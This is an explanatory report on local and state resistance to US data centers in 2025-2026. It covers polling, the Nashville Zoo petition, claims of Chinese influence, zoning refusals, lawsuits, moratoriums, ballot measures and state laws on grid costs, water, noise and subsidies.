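This coalition helps opponents locally because neither party can easily dismiss it, but it may be harder to hold together on other questions. For example, a Democrat worried about carbon emissions might accept a data center that runs on solar power, while a neighbor who wants to preserve farmland might object to the solar panels too.

The results by age are less consistent. Annenberg found that opposition was highest among adults under 30 (70%) and lowest among those 65 and older (57%). A few months earlier, Gallup had found no meaningful difference by age or between cities and rural areas. It did find that 55% of women were strongly opposed, compared with 43% of men, and that total opposition was higher in the Midwest (76%) and South (75%) than in the East (68%) or West (63%).

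### The Nashville Zoo petition

The Tennessee petition that drew more than 500,000 signatures in the second quarter opposed a small data center planned beside the Nashville Zoo. DC Blox, which had earlier withdrawn a project in Henrico County, Virginia, planned a first building of about 69,000 square feet and a later one of 261,000, drawing 50 MW in total. At $10 million per megawatt, the project would be worth about $500 million, less than 1% of the $68 billion that Data Center Watch counted for the quarter.

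The Nashville Zoo launched the petition on June 3, 2026, and had 19,852 verified signatures about a day later, WTVF reported. By the end of June it had about 533,700, according to Fortune (2026). The country singer Brad Paisley, who also objects to AI itself, helped spread it. The zoo mainly argued that nobody knew how constant noise and light would affect its animals, especially the clouded leopards it breeds close to the site. In the petition, it also complained that the developer, DC Blox, had shared no studies or environmental assessments. DC Blox replied that there was no evidence the project would do harm, and that a previous tenant had run a data center on the same property. The zoo's chief executive, Rick Schwartz, said the earlier data center was much smaller.

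DC Blox bought the property in July for $23 million, according to Focal News' *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026). The company then offered to drop the second building and give the zoo part of the land, but the zoo refused, according to Praino's *Nashville Zoo Rejects DC Blox Data Center MOU* (2026). At the end of July, the Metro Council, the city's governing body, adopted Nashville's first zoning rules for data centers, which don't allow one on that site. In August, it voted 27 to 5 to let the city acquire the land by eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use with compensation, according to CoStar News' *Nashville uses eminent domain to block data center near zoo* (2026).

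The company also sued over the city's six-month moratorium on data center permits, but a federal court largely dismissed the case in October, according to Akers in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*. The remaining dispute was over whether the old zoning rules applied to the project. DC Blox had applied for its permits in July, before the new rules existed, and Tennessee law requires a city to review an application under the rules in force when the developer files it. The city's zoning administrator, Joel Hargis, had classified the project as a warehouse, which the old rules allowed, because it would mostly store computers. Courtney Johnston, a council member, argued that filing an incomplete application shouldn't entitle a developer to the old rules.

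On December 3 the Board of Zoning Appeals sided with the zoo (Schiavo, 2026, *Data Center Turned Away From Site Near Nashville Zoo*), ruling that DC Blox could not proceed under the old rules (Montesinos, 2026, *Nashville Zoo gets zoning victory in fight against proposed data center*). The new rules prohibit a data center there, so the decision stops the project unless a court overturns it or the city changes its rules. The petition's half a million signatures may have helped persuade the council to act, but they couldn't settle the legal question before the board.

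The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many local people opposed the project. If all 533,700 had come from Nashville, three-quarters of the city's roughly 700,000 residents, including children, would have signed within a month, so many signers must have lived elsewhere. Change.org lets people sign from anywhere, and signing takes so little effort that it is weak evidence of how much someone cares. Signers also weren't necessarily against data centers in general. Schwartz told Bragg that the zoo objected only to this one's location.

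A much smaller petition may be better evidence of local opinion. McCann reported 3,073 signatures from Lawrence County residents after two weeks, which would be about 7% of the county's roughly 44,000 people. Outsiders can't easily check where the signers live either, but the number is at least plausible, and that many voters could decide a county election.

One popular petition can also distort a national total. Data Center Watch counted about 235,000 signatures on all data center petitions in the first quarter of 2026, less than half the number the zoo's petition collected in June alone. A large rise in signatures between the two quarters therefore partly reflects the popularity of clouded leopards.

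### The claim that China is behind the opposition

Several Republican officials and data center investors have claimed that foreign governments, mainly China's, are funding or encouraging the protests. WIRED reported in June 2026 that Senator Tom Cotton had asked the acting attorney general to investigate Chinese influence on public opinion, and that Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had raised similar concerns with the White House and the FBI. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that places trying to build data centers were being bombarded with foreign propaganda. Kevin O'Leary, who is backing the $100 billion project in Utah, blamed foreign influence for opposition to it.

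China would have a motive to encourage opposition, since data centers matter to the competition over AI, and some evidence suggests that people there have tried. OpenAI reported in June that a cluster of accounts originating in China had used ChatGPT to make images opposing data centers and had spread the message on social media. The images drew on existing worries about energy prices and local effects. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had reached a meaningful audience. That finding is more credible from OpenAI than it would be from an opponent of data centers, because OpenAI needs many data centers and would benefit if people saw the opposition as foreign.

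Graphika, a social media analysis company, had tracked the online debate for a year and found that Americans were leading it. It had found no organized or large-scale foreign campaigns, apart from two partial exceptions. One was a network of accounts with AI-generated avatars that occasionally mentioned American technology companies. The other was a set of Facebook pages that posted AI-generated images against data centers. These pages often had administrators in Bangladesh, who may only have wanted advertising money.

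The funding claim relies heavily on a report by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which advocates for cryptocurrency. The report alleges that a network of nonprofits connects prominent campaigns against data centers to foreign donors, including the Chinese Communist Party. It also cites Chinese state media coverage of the protests and of rising energy costs, but American outlets have covered both subjects extensively. The experts WIRED interviewed were skeptical of the funding claim and thought any foreign interference was probably adding to existing tensions.

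Even if a foreign donor had given money to a national environmental group, that wouldn't show that the money paid for a campaign in a particular county, or that the campaign would have failed without it. Many local groups need very little money to run a Facebook page, write letters and fill a council chamber. Voters in Cascade Locks, Oregon, removed two port officials over a $100 million data center in 2023, long before most Americans had an opinion on the subject.

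Outside support from within the United States is easier to establish. National groups such as Greenpeace, which backs a coalition against data centers, can provide lawyers, research and publicity that a few neighbors couldn't afford. With this help, residents may win cases they would otherwise lose. Accepting it doesn't make their objections insincere, and developers also bring in lawyers and consultants from outside the county.

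About half of Americans, across both parties, already opposed local data centers in Annenberg's spring survey, and the share rose to 61% by July. These polls are the strongest evidence against the idea that China or paid activists created the opposition, because a social media campaign that hardly anyone saw cannot explain opposition this widespread.

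## How does a community stop or delay a data center?

Most Americans who take a side oppose having a data center nearby, but public opposition alone doesn't block a project. Opponents need someone with legal power over the project, such as a county board or a judge, to refuse it, or they need the developer to withdraw because it expects a refusal. Their options depend on how far along the project is.

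### Pressure at hearings

Officials have to let people speak at a public hearing, but they can then vote as they like. Hearings work mainly because elected officials can see how many people turn up, and in a small county a few hundred votes can decide an election.

In Monroe County, Georgia, opponents of the Bolingbroke Technology Center, a roughly $6 billion project, never set up a formal organization. According to Gutierrez, they relied on a Facebook group, yard signs, a column in the local newspaper and regular meetings at a restaurant. On August 5, 2025, several hundred residents came to a county board meeting, which had to move to a larger building, and the board rejected the rezoning five to zero.

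Outside groups can supply expert evidence. Three days before the board in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, voted on Balico's campus, the Southern Environmental Law Center released a Harvard study estimating that the planned gas plant would cause $625 million in health costs. Residents cited the study repeatedly, and Balico had little time to answer it.

A campaign like this costs little and can succeed within months. Developers usually respond by offering concessions, such as quieter equipment or money for the town. Gutierrez found that in every project that reached a public hearing, opponents had settled on their main argument and formed their core coalition before the first one, which suggests that concessions offered at a hearing come too late. But the study covers only projects that opponents stopped or stalled, so it would have missed any cases where late concessions worked.

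It is less clear whether every community can do this. The typical household near Gutierrez's 46 projects earned about $82,000 a year, a little above the national median of $77,000. Only two of the projects were in areas that rank in the top fifth nationally for low-income residents, and only four were in the top fifth for people of color. If the sites had been scattered at random, each number would be about nine. Gutierrez suspects that poorer communities lack the civic organizations they need to win. Developers may also propose fewer data centers in those places, and the study doesn't compare the stalled projects with ones that went ahead.

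### Refusing the rezoning

A council or county board can end an application by voting against the rezoning, and the developer often has to wait before trying again on the same land. The developer can also sue. Two companies did so after Loudoun County, Virginia, turned down a data center and a substation, according to *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications* (Key, 2026).

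Some developers respond to a rejection by offering better terms. In San Marcos, Texas, the planning commission rejected a $1.5 billion data center in March 2025, and that August a council vote fell short of the supermajority the project needed. The developer revived the project with stronger commitments on water use, but local water groups still opposed it because of the risk to the aquifer and the spring-fed river that many residents consider sacred. In February 2026, after more than 130 public comments, the council voted five to two against a preliminary service agreement. Within two months of that vote, the city had restricted the use of drinking water for cooling.

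A Virginia county can also reject a project before rezoning by refusing to amend its comprehensive plan, which sets out the kind of development it wants in each area. On July 7, 2026, the Prince William County board unanimously refused to amend its plan to accommodate Dulles South, a data center project of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026).

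Officials who reject one data center often write stricter rules for later ones. Tucson's mayor and council declined to move forward with a proposal called Project Blue on August 6, 2025, and asked planning staff to draft zoning rules for large data centers, according to the City of Tucson's *Data Centers* page.

Large developers can plan for refusals by pursuing several sites at once. Andrew Batson, who heads data center research at the property firm JLL, estimated that perhaps five to seven of every ten sites a company pursues win approval (Rabb and Banister, 2026, *Data Center Nation*). The developer Tract funded that article but had no control over its content.

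### Google's withdrawal from Franklin Township

Developers who expect to lose usually withdraw before the vote, as they did in 20 of the 46 projects Gutierrez studied. Google's withdrawal from Franklin Township, on the southeast side of Indianapolis, shows why a company might prefer this to a formal denial.

Google wanted to rezone 468 acres of farmland for a campus worth about $1 billion. For nearly six months, it kept its name out of the proposal by using a company called Deep Meadow Ventures. A resident then filed a public records request, which led a reporter at WFYI, the local public radio station, to identify Google on July 1, 2025.

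Residents formed a group called Protect Franklin Township. Its members feared the data center would drain or contaminate local water and raise their electricity bills, according to Mirror Indy (2025), a nonprofit newsroom. They also expected the township to get few permanent jobs and little tax revenue in return.

They lost the first two decisions. A hearing examiner sided with Google, and so did the Metropolitan Development Commission, which handles rezonings in Indianapolis and the rest of Marion County. The commission voted eight to one on August 20 while residents booed and shouted "Sellouts!", according to WFYI's *Google's Indianapolis data center plan advances over neighbors' objections* (2025).

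The elected City-County Council had the final say, and by September most of its members opposed the project. On September 22, minutes before the expected vote, Google's lawyer announced that the company was withdrawing. Google didn't immediately give a reason, but Axios reported in *Google pulls data center project amid opposition* (2025) that the rezoning was likely to fail.

Because Google withdrew its proposal, it could file again after three months instead of waiting the year that a denial would have required. Andrew Filler, who organized Protect Franklin Township, said his group would stay vigilant for this reason, according to WFYI's *Google backs down from proposed data center after months of community pushback* (2025). Google could also build elsewhere. Two council members told Mirror Indy they would consider a data center in their own districts, and the company already had one under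 construction in Fort Wayne.

Officials can sometimes prevent this kind of exit. By refusing to let Balico withdraw, the Pittsylvania County board stopped the company from resubmitting freely.

Even companies with plenty of money and lawyers give up sites. Residents and elected officials had been fighting Amazon's plans for data centers on a former George Washington University campus in Ashburn, Virginia, when the company dropped them in October 2026 (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*). Ashburn is in Loudoun County, which has more data centers than almost anywhere else in the world, so living near data centers doesn't necessarily make a community more welcoming to new ones.

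### Two Indianapolis projects that avoided the council

Opponents elsewhere in Indianapolis couldn't repeat the Franklin Township victory, because the council never got to vote on the projects they were fighting.

Sabey Data Centers planned to build on 130 acres in Decatur Township that were already zoned for industry. Mirror Indy reported that the company could bypass the council because it needed only adjustments to the rules for the property. Opponents argued that the city was stretching its industrial zoning to cover a use the rules weren't clearly written for.

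On the east side of Indianapolis, DC Blox, the company behind the project beside the Nashville Zoo, applied for a use variance, which lets an owner use land in a way the zoning prohibits without changing the zoning. The city's Metropolitan Development Commission can grant one without the council's approval.

On July 14, 2026, council member Jesse Brown called on the commission to impose a moratorium at its meeting the next day. He warned that developers could file applications if the city waited for the full council to vote in August. The commission's six-to-one vote for DC Blox's campus gave the company the last local approval it needed, according to Indy Politics. Five weeks later, the commission stopped approving new data centers.

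Franklin Township residents could try to sway a vote by elected officials, whereas on the east side DC Blox had to persuade only a commission, which had also sided with Google. The Franklin Township residents therefore weren't necessarily better organized than those on the east side.

### The lawsuit against Prince William Digital Gateway

A lawsuit can undo an approval after opponents have lost the vote. Judges rarely reconsider whether a rezoning was a good idea, but they will check whether the local government followed the required procedure. In Prince William County, Virginia, a court voided the rezonings for Digital Gateway, the largest project in Data Center Watch's first report, because of mistakes in newspaper notices.

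QTS and Compass wanted to build as many as 37 data centers on about 2,100 acres beside Manassas National Battlefield Park. The idea began in late 2020, when landowners interested in selling approached county board members, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia's future* (2026). The board amended the county's comprehensive plan in November 2022 to allow data centers there. In December 2023, after a hearing that lasted about 27 hours, it approved three rezonings 4 to 3, as Potomac Local News reported in *Digital Gateway Projects Halted*.

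The American Battlefield Trust, a homeowners' association and local residents filed two lawsuits the following month. Virginia gives opponents only 30 days to challenge a rezoning. A county judge, Kimberly Irving, voided the rezonings in August 2025, and the Virginia Court of Appeals unanimously upheld her decision on March 31, 2026.

According to the law firm Williams Mullen's *Digital Gateway in Jeopardy* (2026), the court found that the county hadn't published its two notices at least six days apart and had held the hearing too soon after the second. The court also found that the county hadn't made the proposed ordinances available to the public when the notices ran.

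The county and the developers argued that the opponents had known about the hearing. In Virginia, knowing about a hearing or taking part in it can excuse mistakes in the written notices that a county sends to neighbors. The court ruled that this exception doesn't extend to newspaper notices, which protect the whole community's chance to participate. The county also cited a rule that excuses a county when a newspaper fails to print a notice, but the court held the county responsible because its staff had never answered the newspaper's request for confirmation.

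Poor publicity can justify voiding a decision even when the hearing lasted 27 hours. Residents can't prepare properly for a hearing on ordinances they haven't been able to read, and some of those who stayed away might have come if they had read them.

After the ruling, the county could still have published correct notices and voted again to allow data centers on the site, but by then voters had removed the board members who supported the project. Betsy Merritt, a lawyer at the National Trust for Historic Preservation, said that the new board would not have approved it. The board and Compass dropped their appeals in April 2026. QTS continued its appeal alone until July 2, when it withdrew from the Virginia Supreme Court case and terminated the project, according to Potomac Local News' *QTS Withdraws Supreme Court Appeal, Ending Proposed Digital Gateway Data Center Project* (2026).

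Merritt credited public opposition with ending the project. The opponents probably needed to win both the lawsuit and the elections. The old board could have responded to a loss in court by approving the rezonings again within months. Without the court ruling, the new board would have had to revoke rezonings that the companies already held, which is much harder than refusing new ones.

Digital Gateway lost the county's support and one of its two developers in the second quarter of 2026, but it isn't clear whether Data Center Watch included the project among the 45 it counted for that quarter. A count of new cases would leave it out, because it had been on the list since the first report. That report valued the project at $24.7 billion, while other projections ranged from $5 billion to $20 billion.

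The amendment to the comprehensive plan was still in force in late November 2026. It does not give anyone the right to build, but a future board could approve new rezonings on the same land without changing the plan first.

The lawsuits took two and a half years, and the whole dispute lasted about five. The county had approved $1.6 million in legal expenses by the time of the appeals ruling, according to News From The States. A community group without the support of a large organization might struggle to pay for a case that long.

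A developer can reduce the risk by checking every notice before the hearing, since it has more to lose from a mistake than the county does. Virginia's legislature also made mistakes less likely in 2025 by dropping the requirement to publish the two notices at least six days apart, though this came too late for Digital Gateway.

Another defense is to argue that the opponents have no right to sue. In Virginia, they must own or occupy property close to the site and show that the project would harm them in a way it wouldn't harm the general public. The court applied this test to each of the three rezonings separately and found at least one qualifying plaintiff for each, citing harms such as noise, traffic and damage to wells. Williams Mullen advises developers to assume that opponents of a large project will pass the test.

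### Power lines and substations

Opponents who lose the zoning vote can still contest the equipment that would bring power to the site, and a large campus needs a lot of it. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, which opposed Digital Gateway, said the project's plans showed 14 substations and several 500-kilovolt transmission lines.

A county can refuse permission for some of this equipment, as Loudoun County did with the substation now in court, according to Key. But in Virginia, state approval of the larger lines generally overrides local zoning.

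These challenges are more effective at delaying a data center than at stopping it. Utilities usually have a duty to serve their customers, so regulators are more likely to move a line or impose conditions than to reject it outright. But their decisions can take a long time. Plaza 500 in Fairfax County was still waiting for the state's decision on its power lines six months after the county's initial approval.

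A developer can avoid much of this by choosing land next to an existing high-voltage line. It can also pay for a less intrusive route or generate power on site, although a gas plant may provoke opposition too.

### Elections and recalls

Voters can remove officials who support a data center, but often not until long after the approval. In February 2023, the town council in Warrenton, Virginia, voted four to three to grant Amazon a special use permit, against the planning commission's recommendation. All four members who voted for the permit lost their seats in November 2024, according to Gutierrez. The new council reversed the approval, and a court later ruled the permit illegal.

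A recall can be much quicker, though not every state allows one. In Cascade Locks, Oregon, voters recalled two port officials in June 2023, and the new board canceled the data center the next month.

Officials sometimes change their minds without losing an election. The Board of Aldermen in Peculiar, Missouri, approved Diode Ventures' rezoning request six to zero in April 2024. Six months later, after a backlash over the project and its secrecy agreements, the same board voted unanimously to remove data centers from the city's zoning code.

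A developer's best defense is to move fast. In many states, a company that has valid permits and has spent substantial money on construction gains a vested right to finish under the existing rules, even if a newly elected government changes them. A written agreement with the local government also helps, although King George County, Virginia, disputed whether its agreement with Amazon was enforceable.

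The elections in Warrenton and Cascade Locks may not be a good guide to other places, because both are small and one project can dominate a campaign there. In September 2026, Data Center Watch found only limited evidence that candidates' positions on data centers consistently decided elections. But incumbents may still become cautious, especially if a neighboring town has just voted out its council.

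### What a moratorium does

A moratorium stops a local government from accepting or approving data center applications for a set period. It doesn't reject any particular project or change the zoning of any land. Projects that already have their approvals can generally go ahead, and whether pending applications can continue depends on state law and the ordinance's wording.

In October 2026, Michigan City, Indiana, debated a draft data center moratorium that would have suspended approvals until the city added data center rules to its zoning ordinance or until July 31, 2028 (Gallenberger, 2026, *Debate continues over Michigan City data center moratorium language*).

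Officials are supposed to use a moratorium to write new rules. They might study how much water and power the area can spare, then set noise limits and minimum distances from homes, and decide which districts should allow data centers. A moratorium with no such purpose is harder to defend in court. In 2002, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Tahoe-Sierra* that a 32-month pause on building around Lake Tahoe didn't automatically entitle landowners to compensation. But the Court suggested that pauses of more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

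Indianapolis began writing its data center rules before it adopted a pause. At the start of July 2026, the city advanced a special zoning district for data centers, modeled on its rules for medium industry, but did not act on calls for a moratorium, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *Indy advances data center zoning district, ignores calls for moratorium* (2026). If developers have to rezone land into that district, the council will get to vote on projects like Sabey's, which avoided a council vote under the old rules.

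The council then backed a moratorium on August 10 (Weddle, 2026, *Indy council advances pause on data centers*). The Metropolitan Development Commission gave final approval on August 19 to the moratorium, which bars new data centers in Marion County through 2027 (Cassel, 2026, *New data centers temporarily banned in Marion County*). Franklin Township is in Marion County, so the pause also protects the residents who worried that Google would return.

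Developers can wait out a short moratorium, since they may need more than a year to secure power anyway. They can also try to file before it takes effect, a risk Brown had warned about, or they may persuade officials not to adopt one. In October 2026, Fort Wayne's council voted down both a moratorium and a proposed commission to study the effects of very large data centers (Green, 2026, *Fort Wayne City Council nixes data center moratorium*).

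### Restrictions adopted before anyone proposes a data center

Some local governments now act before a developer arrives. Data Center Watch's September newsletter describes four such moratoriums, all adopted in 2026.

| Place | Adopted | Length | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior, Wisconsin | June 16 | One year | Google had proposed a $2 billion data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota |
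| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | June 30 | 18 months | The county wanted time to write land-use rules and environmental standards |
| Harpersville, Alabama | August 3 | Six months | Developers had approached neighboring communities |
| Independence County, Arkansas | August 10 | Through 2031 | Officials were worried about the local water supply |

The first three are short and mainly give local governments time to write rules. Independence County's will last more than five years, so for most developers it is close to a ban. One Kentucky county became the first in its state to permanently ban data center construction, according to a September Kentucky Lantern headline that Data Center Watch linked to. Local officials could still repeal a permanent ban, and a court or the state legislature could override it, but it has no end date that a developer can plan around.

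The city council of Jefferson, Texas, took a weaker measure on August 10, when it unanimously passed a resolution opposing data center development. A resolution like this usually doesn't bind anyone, but developers can see from it what to expect if they apply.

Adopting these restrictions is much easier than stopping an existing project. No landowner is about to sell, no developer has hired lawyers, and officials don't have to turn down a specific offer of tax revenue. But officials also know less about what they are giving up. A county that bans every data center because of its water supply would also exclude designs that use very little water.

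Restrictions can also spread. Superior and Harpersville acted because of what was happening nearby, and each new moratorium may push developers toward neighbors that don't have one. Gutierrez found that new or proposed rules followed local opposition in all seven projects the study examined closely, and that these rules and proposals influenced neighboring jurisdictions.

A count of stalled projects leaves out those that a moratorium deters before they are proposed. A company that reads about Independence County's moratorium and looks elsewhere files nothing and announces no investment. The county may never learn that the company was considering it.

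But some moratoriums may not have kept a data center away. Perhaps no developer would have chosen Harpersville anyway. To estimate the effect, researchers could compare new proposals in counties that adopted moratoriums with those in similar counties that didn't. They would also have to check whether developers had simply moved their proposals to a neighboring county, in which case the moratoriums would have changed where data centers are built but not how many.

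### The 2026 ballot measures

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to CNBC's count, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The side that wanted to restrict data centers won 40 of them (Williams, 2026, *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures*), losing only in Harwood, North Dakota. The other measures were in California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, Ohio and Wisconsin (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

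In late September, Data Center Watch had reported only 17 measures advancing. Others may have qualified later, or the trackers may define a data center measure differently. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the tracker that Mahoney linked to, uses a broad definition that includes bans, megawatt limits, referendums on particular rezonings or developer agreements, requirements that voters approve future projects, and advisory questions.

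The legal effects of these measures vary. A referendum can cancel a rezoning that a council has already approved, while an advisory vote does not bind the council. Mahoney wrote that voters outside Harwood had either banned data centers or halted every planned facility in their communities. That claim seems too strong if any of the measures were advisory or concerned a single site.

Opponents of data centers won 40 of the 41 votes, but they might win less often elsewhere. Citizens, not elected officials, initiated more than half of the measures, and people are more likely to collect signatures where they expect to win. Still, Mahoney reported that 77% of voters rejected data center development, which is within the range of 70% to 81% that national polls found earlier in the year among people who took a side. The towns that voted may therefore not be much more hostile to data centers than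 the rest of the country.

A ballot measure lets opponents act without a sympathetic council. But they usually have to collect signatures and wait for an election, and a developer may win its permits in the meantime. A local ban also applies only within that town or county, so a developer can take the same project to a neighboring one.

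## What rules have states made for data centers?

A state can set the same rules for data centers in every county, while a county's ban applies only within its own borders. According to TechSpot, Data Center Watch counted 30 state legislatures that had introduced or adopted measures on siting, electricity or water in its report on the second quarter of 2026. 凤凰网 gives the figure as about 30.

Neither account separates states that passed a measure from those that only considered one, and most bills never become law. A state where a single legislator introduced a bill that was never debated therefore counts the same as Virginia, which had enacted nine data center laws by mid-June.

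### How many bills became law

Debtwire, a financial news service, published the most useful count in *Data center moratorium threats, incentive pullbacks, energy costs dominate YTD26 state-level legislative* (2026). By June 14, 2026, legislators in 46 states had filed about 200 data center bills, and 16 states had enacted 30 laws. The comparison with Data Center Watch isn't exact, because Debtwire includes tax laws and Data Center Watch may include governors' orders, but the number of states with new laws is probably well below 30.

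Other trackers get different totals, mostly because they search for different things. LexisNexis' *Data Centers Become Public Enemy No. 1 for Some States* counted only bills with "data center" in the title or summary, and found nearly 300 in 39 states by May 15. Ten states had enacted at least one. The National Conference of State Legislatures had counted more than 150 bills on data centers' energy use alone by May. The Washington Post's count of all data center bills reached at least 375 soon after midyear, according to SEJ's *How The Data Center Backlash Is Growing In U.S. Statehouses* (2026).

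The number of laws has grown much less than the number of bills. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, reported that states considered 238 data center bills in 2025 and that 21 states enacted more than 40 of them. *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (Bernard, 2026) counted about 473 bills in the 2026 legislative sessions, of which 47 had passed by the end of July. Those 47 include resolutions and a few measures from 2025, so fewer than 47 were new laws.

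The content of the bills has changed more than the number that pass. Bernard, who tracks the bills for an environmental justice group, found that 11% of those in his newer review would create or increase incentives for data centers, down from 32% in his review a year earlier. Of the 47 measures that passed, 16 imposed new regulations, nine cut incentives, and 12 involved collecting data or ordering a study.

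### Paying for the grid

Ten of Debtwire's 30 laws are mainly meant to keep data centers' costs off other customers' bills. States usually do this through large-load tariffs.

Virginia has one of the more detailed tariffs. In November 2025 the State Corporation Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, approved a new rate class, starting in January 2027, for Dominion Energy customers that use 25 MW or more. These customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60% of the generation, even if they use less. Without these minimums, Dominion could recover some of the cost of unused capacity from households. A 2026 law, SB 253, directs the commission to ensure that residential customers don't subsidize users of this size.

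South Dakota's SB 135 requires utilities to set rules that make data centers cover the costs they cause, even if a project halts or needs less electricity than its developer forecast, according to NCEL (2026), an organization of environmental legislators. Governor Larry Rhoden signed it on March 24, 2026, together with HB 1038, which concerns the state's Public Utilities Commission. Debtwire's analysis describes HB 1038 as requiring the commission to assess data centers' actual service costs, but the bill's title, quoted in Debtwire's *State-level data center acts 2026* (2026), only allows the commission "to assess actual costs to data centers". South Dakota had few data centers when it passed these laws. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026) counted seven in February.

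Several other states passed similar laws in the spring.

| State and law | Applies to | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia SB 253 | Users of 25 MW or more | Regulator must ensure that households don't subsidize them |
| Oklahoma HB 2992 | New users of 75 MW or more | Customer pays the full cost of its utility service |
| Alabama SB 270 | Data centers of 150 MW or more | Contract must recover the added cost of serving the site |
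| Idaho HB 911 | New large loads | Regulator must approve a contract before service begins |
| Tennessee SB 2128 | Data centers, proposed or existing | Owner pays for all the infrastructure the site needs |

A 50 MW data center, like the one DC Blox planned beside the Nashville Zoo, would be large enough for Virginia's rule to cover but too small for Oklahoma's or Alabama's. Developers can avoid a rule by designing a site just under its threshold, or by building in stages if the regulator doesn't add the stages together.

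Idaho's law looks like the easiest to enforce. A new large customer, such as a data center, can't get electricity until the Public Utilities Commission has approved its contract, so the commission doesn't need to catch violations later. The contract has to pass a "no harm test" for existing customers. Governor Brad Little signed the law on April 10.

Tennessee's law forbids agreements that shift the cost of a data center's infrastructure to anyone but its owner or operator. This rule is hard to apply when equipment serves several customers, as utility equipment often does. If a new transmission line serves a data center and also makes a nearby town's supply more reliable, someone has to decide how much of the line the data center needs. Utility regulators have argued over such questions for decades, and large customers can afford good lawyers to argue for a smaller share.

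None of these laws does much to hold down prices in regional power auctions.

### Water

Idaho's other data center law, HB 895, restricts where new sites can get water. Its stated purpose is to ensure that future data centers either use cooling systems that don't consume water or get their water from a city, a water district, or a water and sewer district. Little signed it on April 2.

The law mainly prevents a data center from using its own water rights for evaporative cooling, in a dry state where farmers depend on theirs. A developer can still use evaporative cooling if a public system agrees to supply the water. This seems a sensible compromise, because a public utility knows how much water it can spare and residents have an official to complain to. But a small town that wants the tax revenue may agree to supply more water than it should.

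Utah's HB 76, which Governor Spencer Cox signed on March 23, relies on disclosure. Large data centers must communicate with their water providers and report their water use before construction and then every year. The law includes ways to enforce these requirements. The report before construction is probably more useful to neighbors, because it could come while they can still influence the project.

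Starting January 1, 2027, Virginia water suppliers that already report to the State Water Control Board must also report how much drinking water and reclaimed water they deliver each month to data centers with air permits. A supplier has less reason than a developer to understate the amount, but the reports won't include water that a data center pumps for itself.

### Siting and noise

Local governments still decide where most data centers go, and the new state laws mostly add to what they must study before deciding. Virginia's HB 153, signed on April 13, covers new facilities that use 100 MW or more. Before a locality approves a rezoning, special exception or special use permit for one, it must have the developer assess how the facility's noise would affect homes and schools within 500 feet of the property. The locality may also require a study of effects on water, farmland, parks, historic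 sites and forests.

The law sets no noise limit, so a county board can approve a data center even after reading that it will be loud. It doesn't apply to by-right projects or to expansions of approved sites by less than 100 MW, though an expansion just under that limit would be larger than many entire data centers.

Still, the study gives residents information they would otherwise have to pay for. A county that skipped it would probably risk a lawsuit like the one in which a court voided Prince William Digital Gateway's rezonings over newspaper notices. Virginia's previous governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a similar bill in 2025.

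Debtwire's summaries of the 30 laws don't mention any statewide minimum distance between data centers and homes. Some officials have asked for one. In March, the mayor of Wellington, Florida, urged state lawmakers to restrict large data centers near homes and schools, according to Data Center Watch. Florida's SB 484, enacted in May, leaves zoning to local governments and confirms that they can set stricter standards or deny projects.

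### Tax exemptions

Forty states subsidize data centers, most often by exempting their equipment from sales tax, according to CBPP's *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026). CBPP, a think tank that favors repealing these subsidies, reports that Texas and Virginia each lose more than $1 billion a year to them. At a sales tax rate of 6%, the exemption saves data centers $60 million on every $1 billion of equipment, and they save again each time they replace their chips.

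In 2026, lawmakers in at least 25 states introduced bills to repeal or restrict data center subsidies, and eight states passed one. Only Maine repealed all of its subsidies. Its LD 713, signed on April 23, excludes data centers that open on or after August 1, 2026, from the state's exemption for business equipment and from another incentive program. Expansions that open after that date are also excluded from the equipment exemption.

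Maine gave up little, since it had only eight data centers in February, by Scott's count, while Virginia had 570. In March, Virginia senators backed repealing the state's exemption, worth about $1.6 billion a year, according to Data Center Watch, but none of the nine Virginia laws on Debtwire's June list repeals it.

Some states have paused their subsidies instead. Arizona won't accept applications from new data centers between July 2026 and June 2029. The governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio have also paused their states' programs, and Nebraska's governor has blocked data centers from the state's main incentive program. Governors can make these decisions quickly, but they or their successors can also reverse them quickly.

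A pause also tends to spare data centers that already qualify. This is fair to companies that relied on a promise when they invested, but the state gets little of the money back at first. The pause may even help existing operators by making it more expensive for new ones to compete.

### Secrecy

Bernard found that bills to limit nondisclosure agreements between developers and officials became more common in 2026. CBPP mentions a Minnesota proposal to ban the agreements for any project that gets a subsidy. Data Center Watch reports that some states have restricted such agreements, but Debtwire's summaries of the 30 laws don't mention a general ban.

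Oklahoma's HB 2992, a law on electricity costs that Governor Kevin Stitt signed on May 11, also requires a new customer of 75 MW or more to notify adjoining landowners, the county commissioners and the state utility regulator within 60 days of acquiring land. Officials may still have signed a secrecy agreement by then, but the neighbors will at least know that a large project is coming.

The notice could still arrive late. If an option to buy doesn't count as acquiring land, the 60 days might not begin until after the county has voted on the rezoning.

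### Maine's veto

By June, lawmakers in 15 states had introduced bills for a moratorium on approving new data centers, according to a memo by the North Dakota Legislature (2026) that cites the National Conference of State Legislatures. Most of the bills never reached a floor vote.

Maine was the first state whose legislature passed a moratorium on data centers. LD 307, which it approved on April 15, would have paused data centers above 20 MW until November 2027, according to Latitude Media. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill that month. She said she supported a moratorium in principle but objected that the bill did not exempt a particular local project. An attempt to override her veto failed on April 29.

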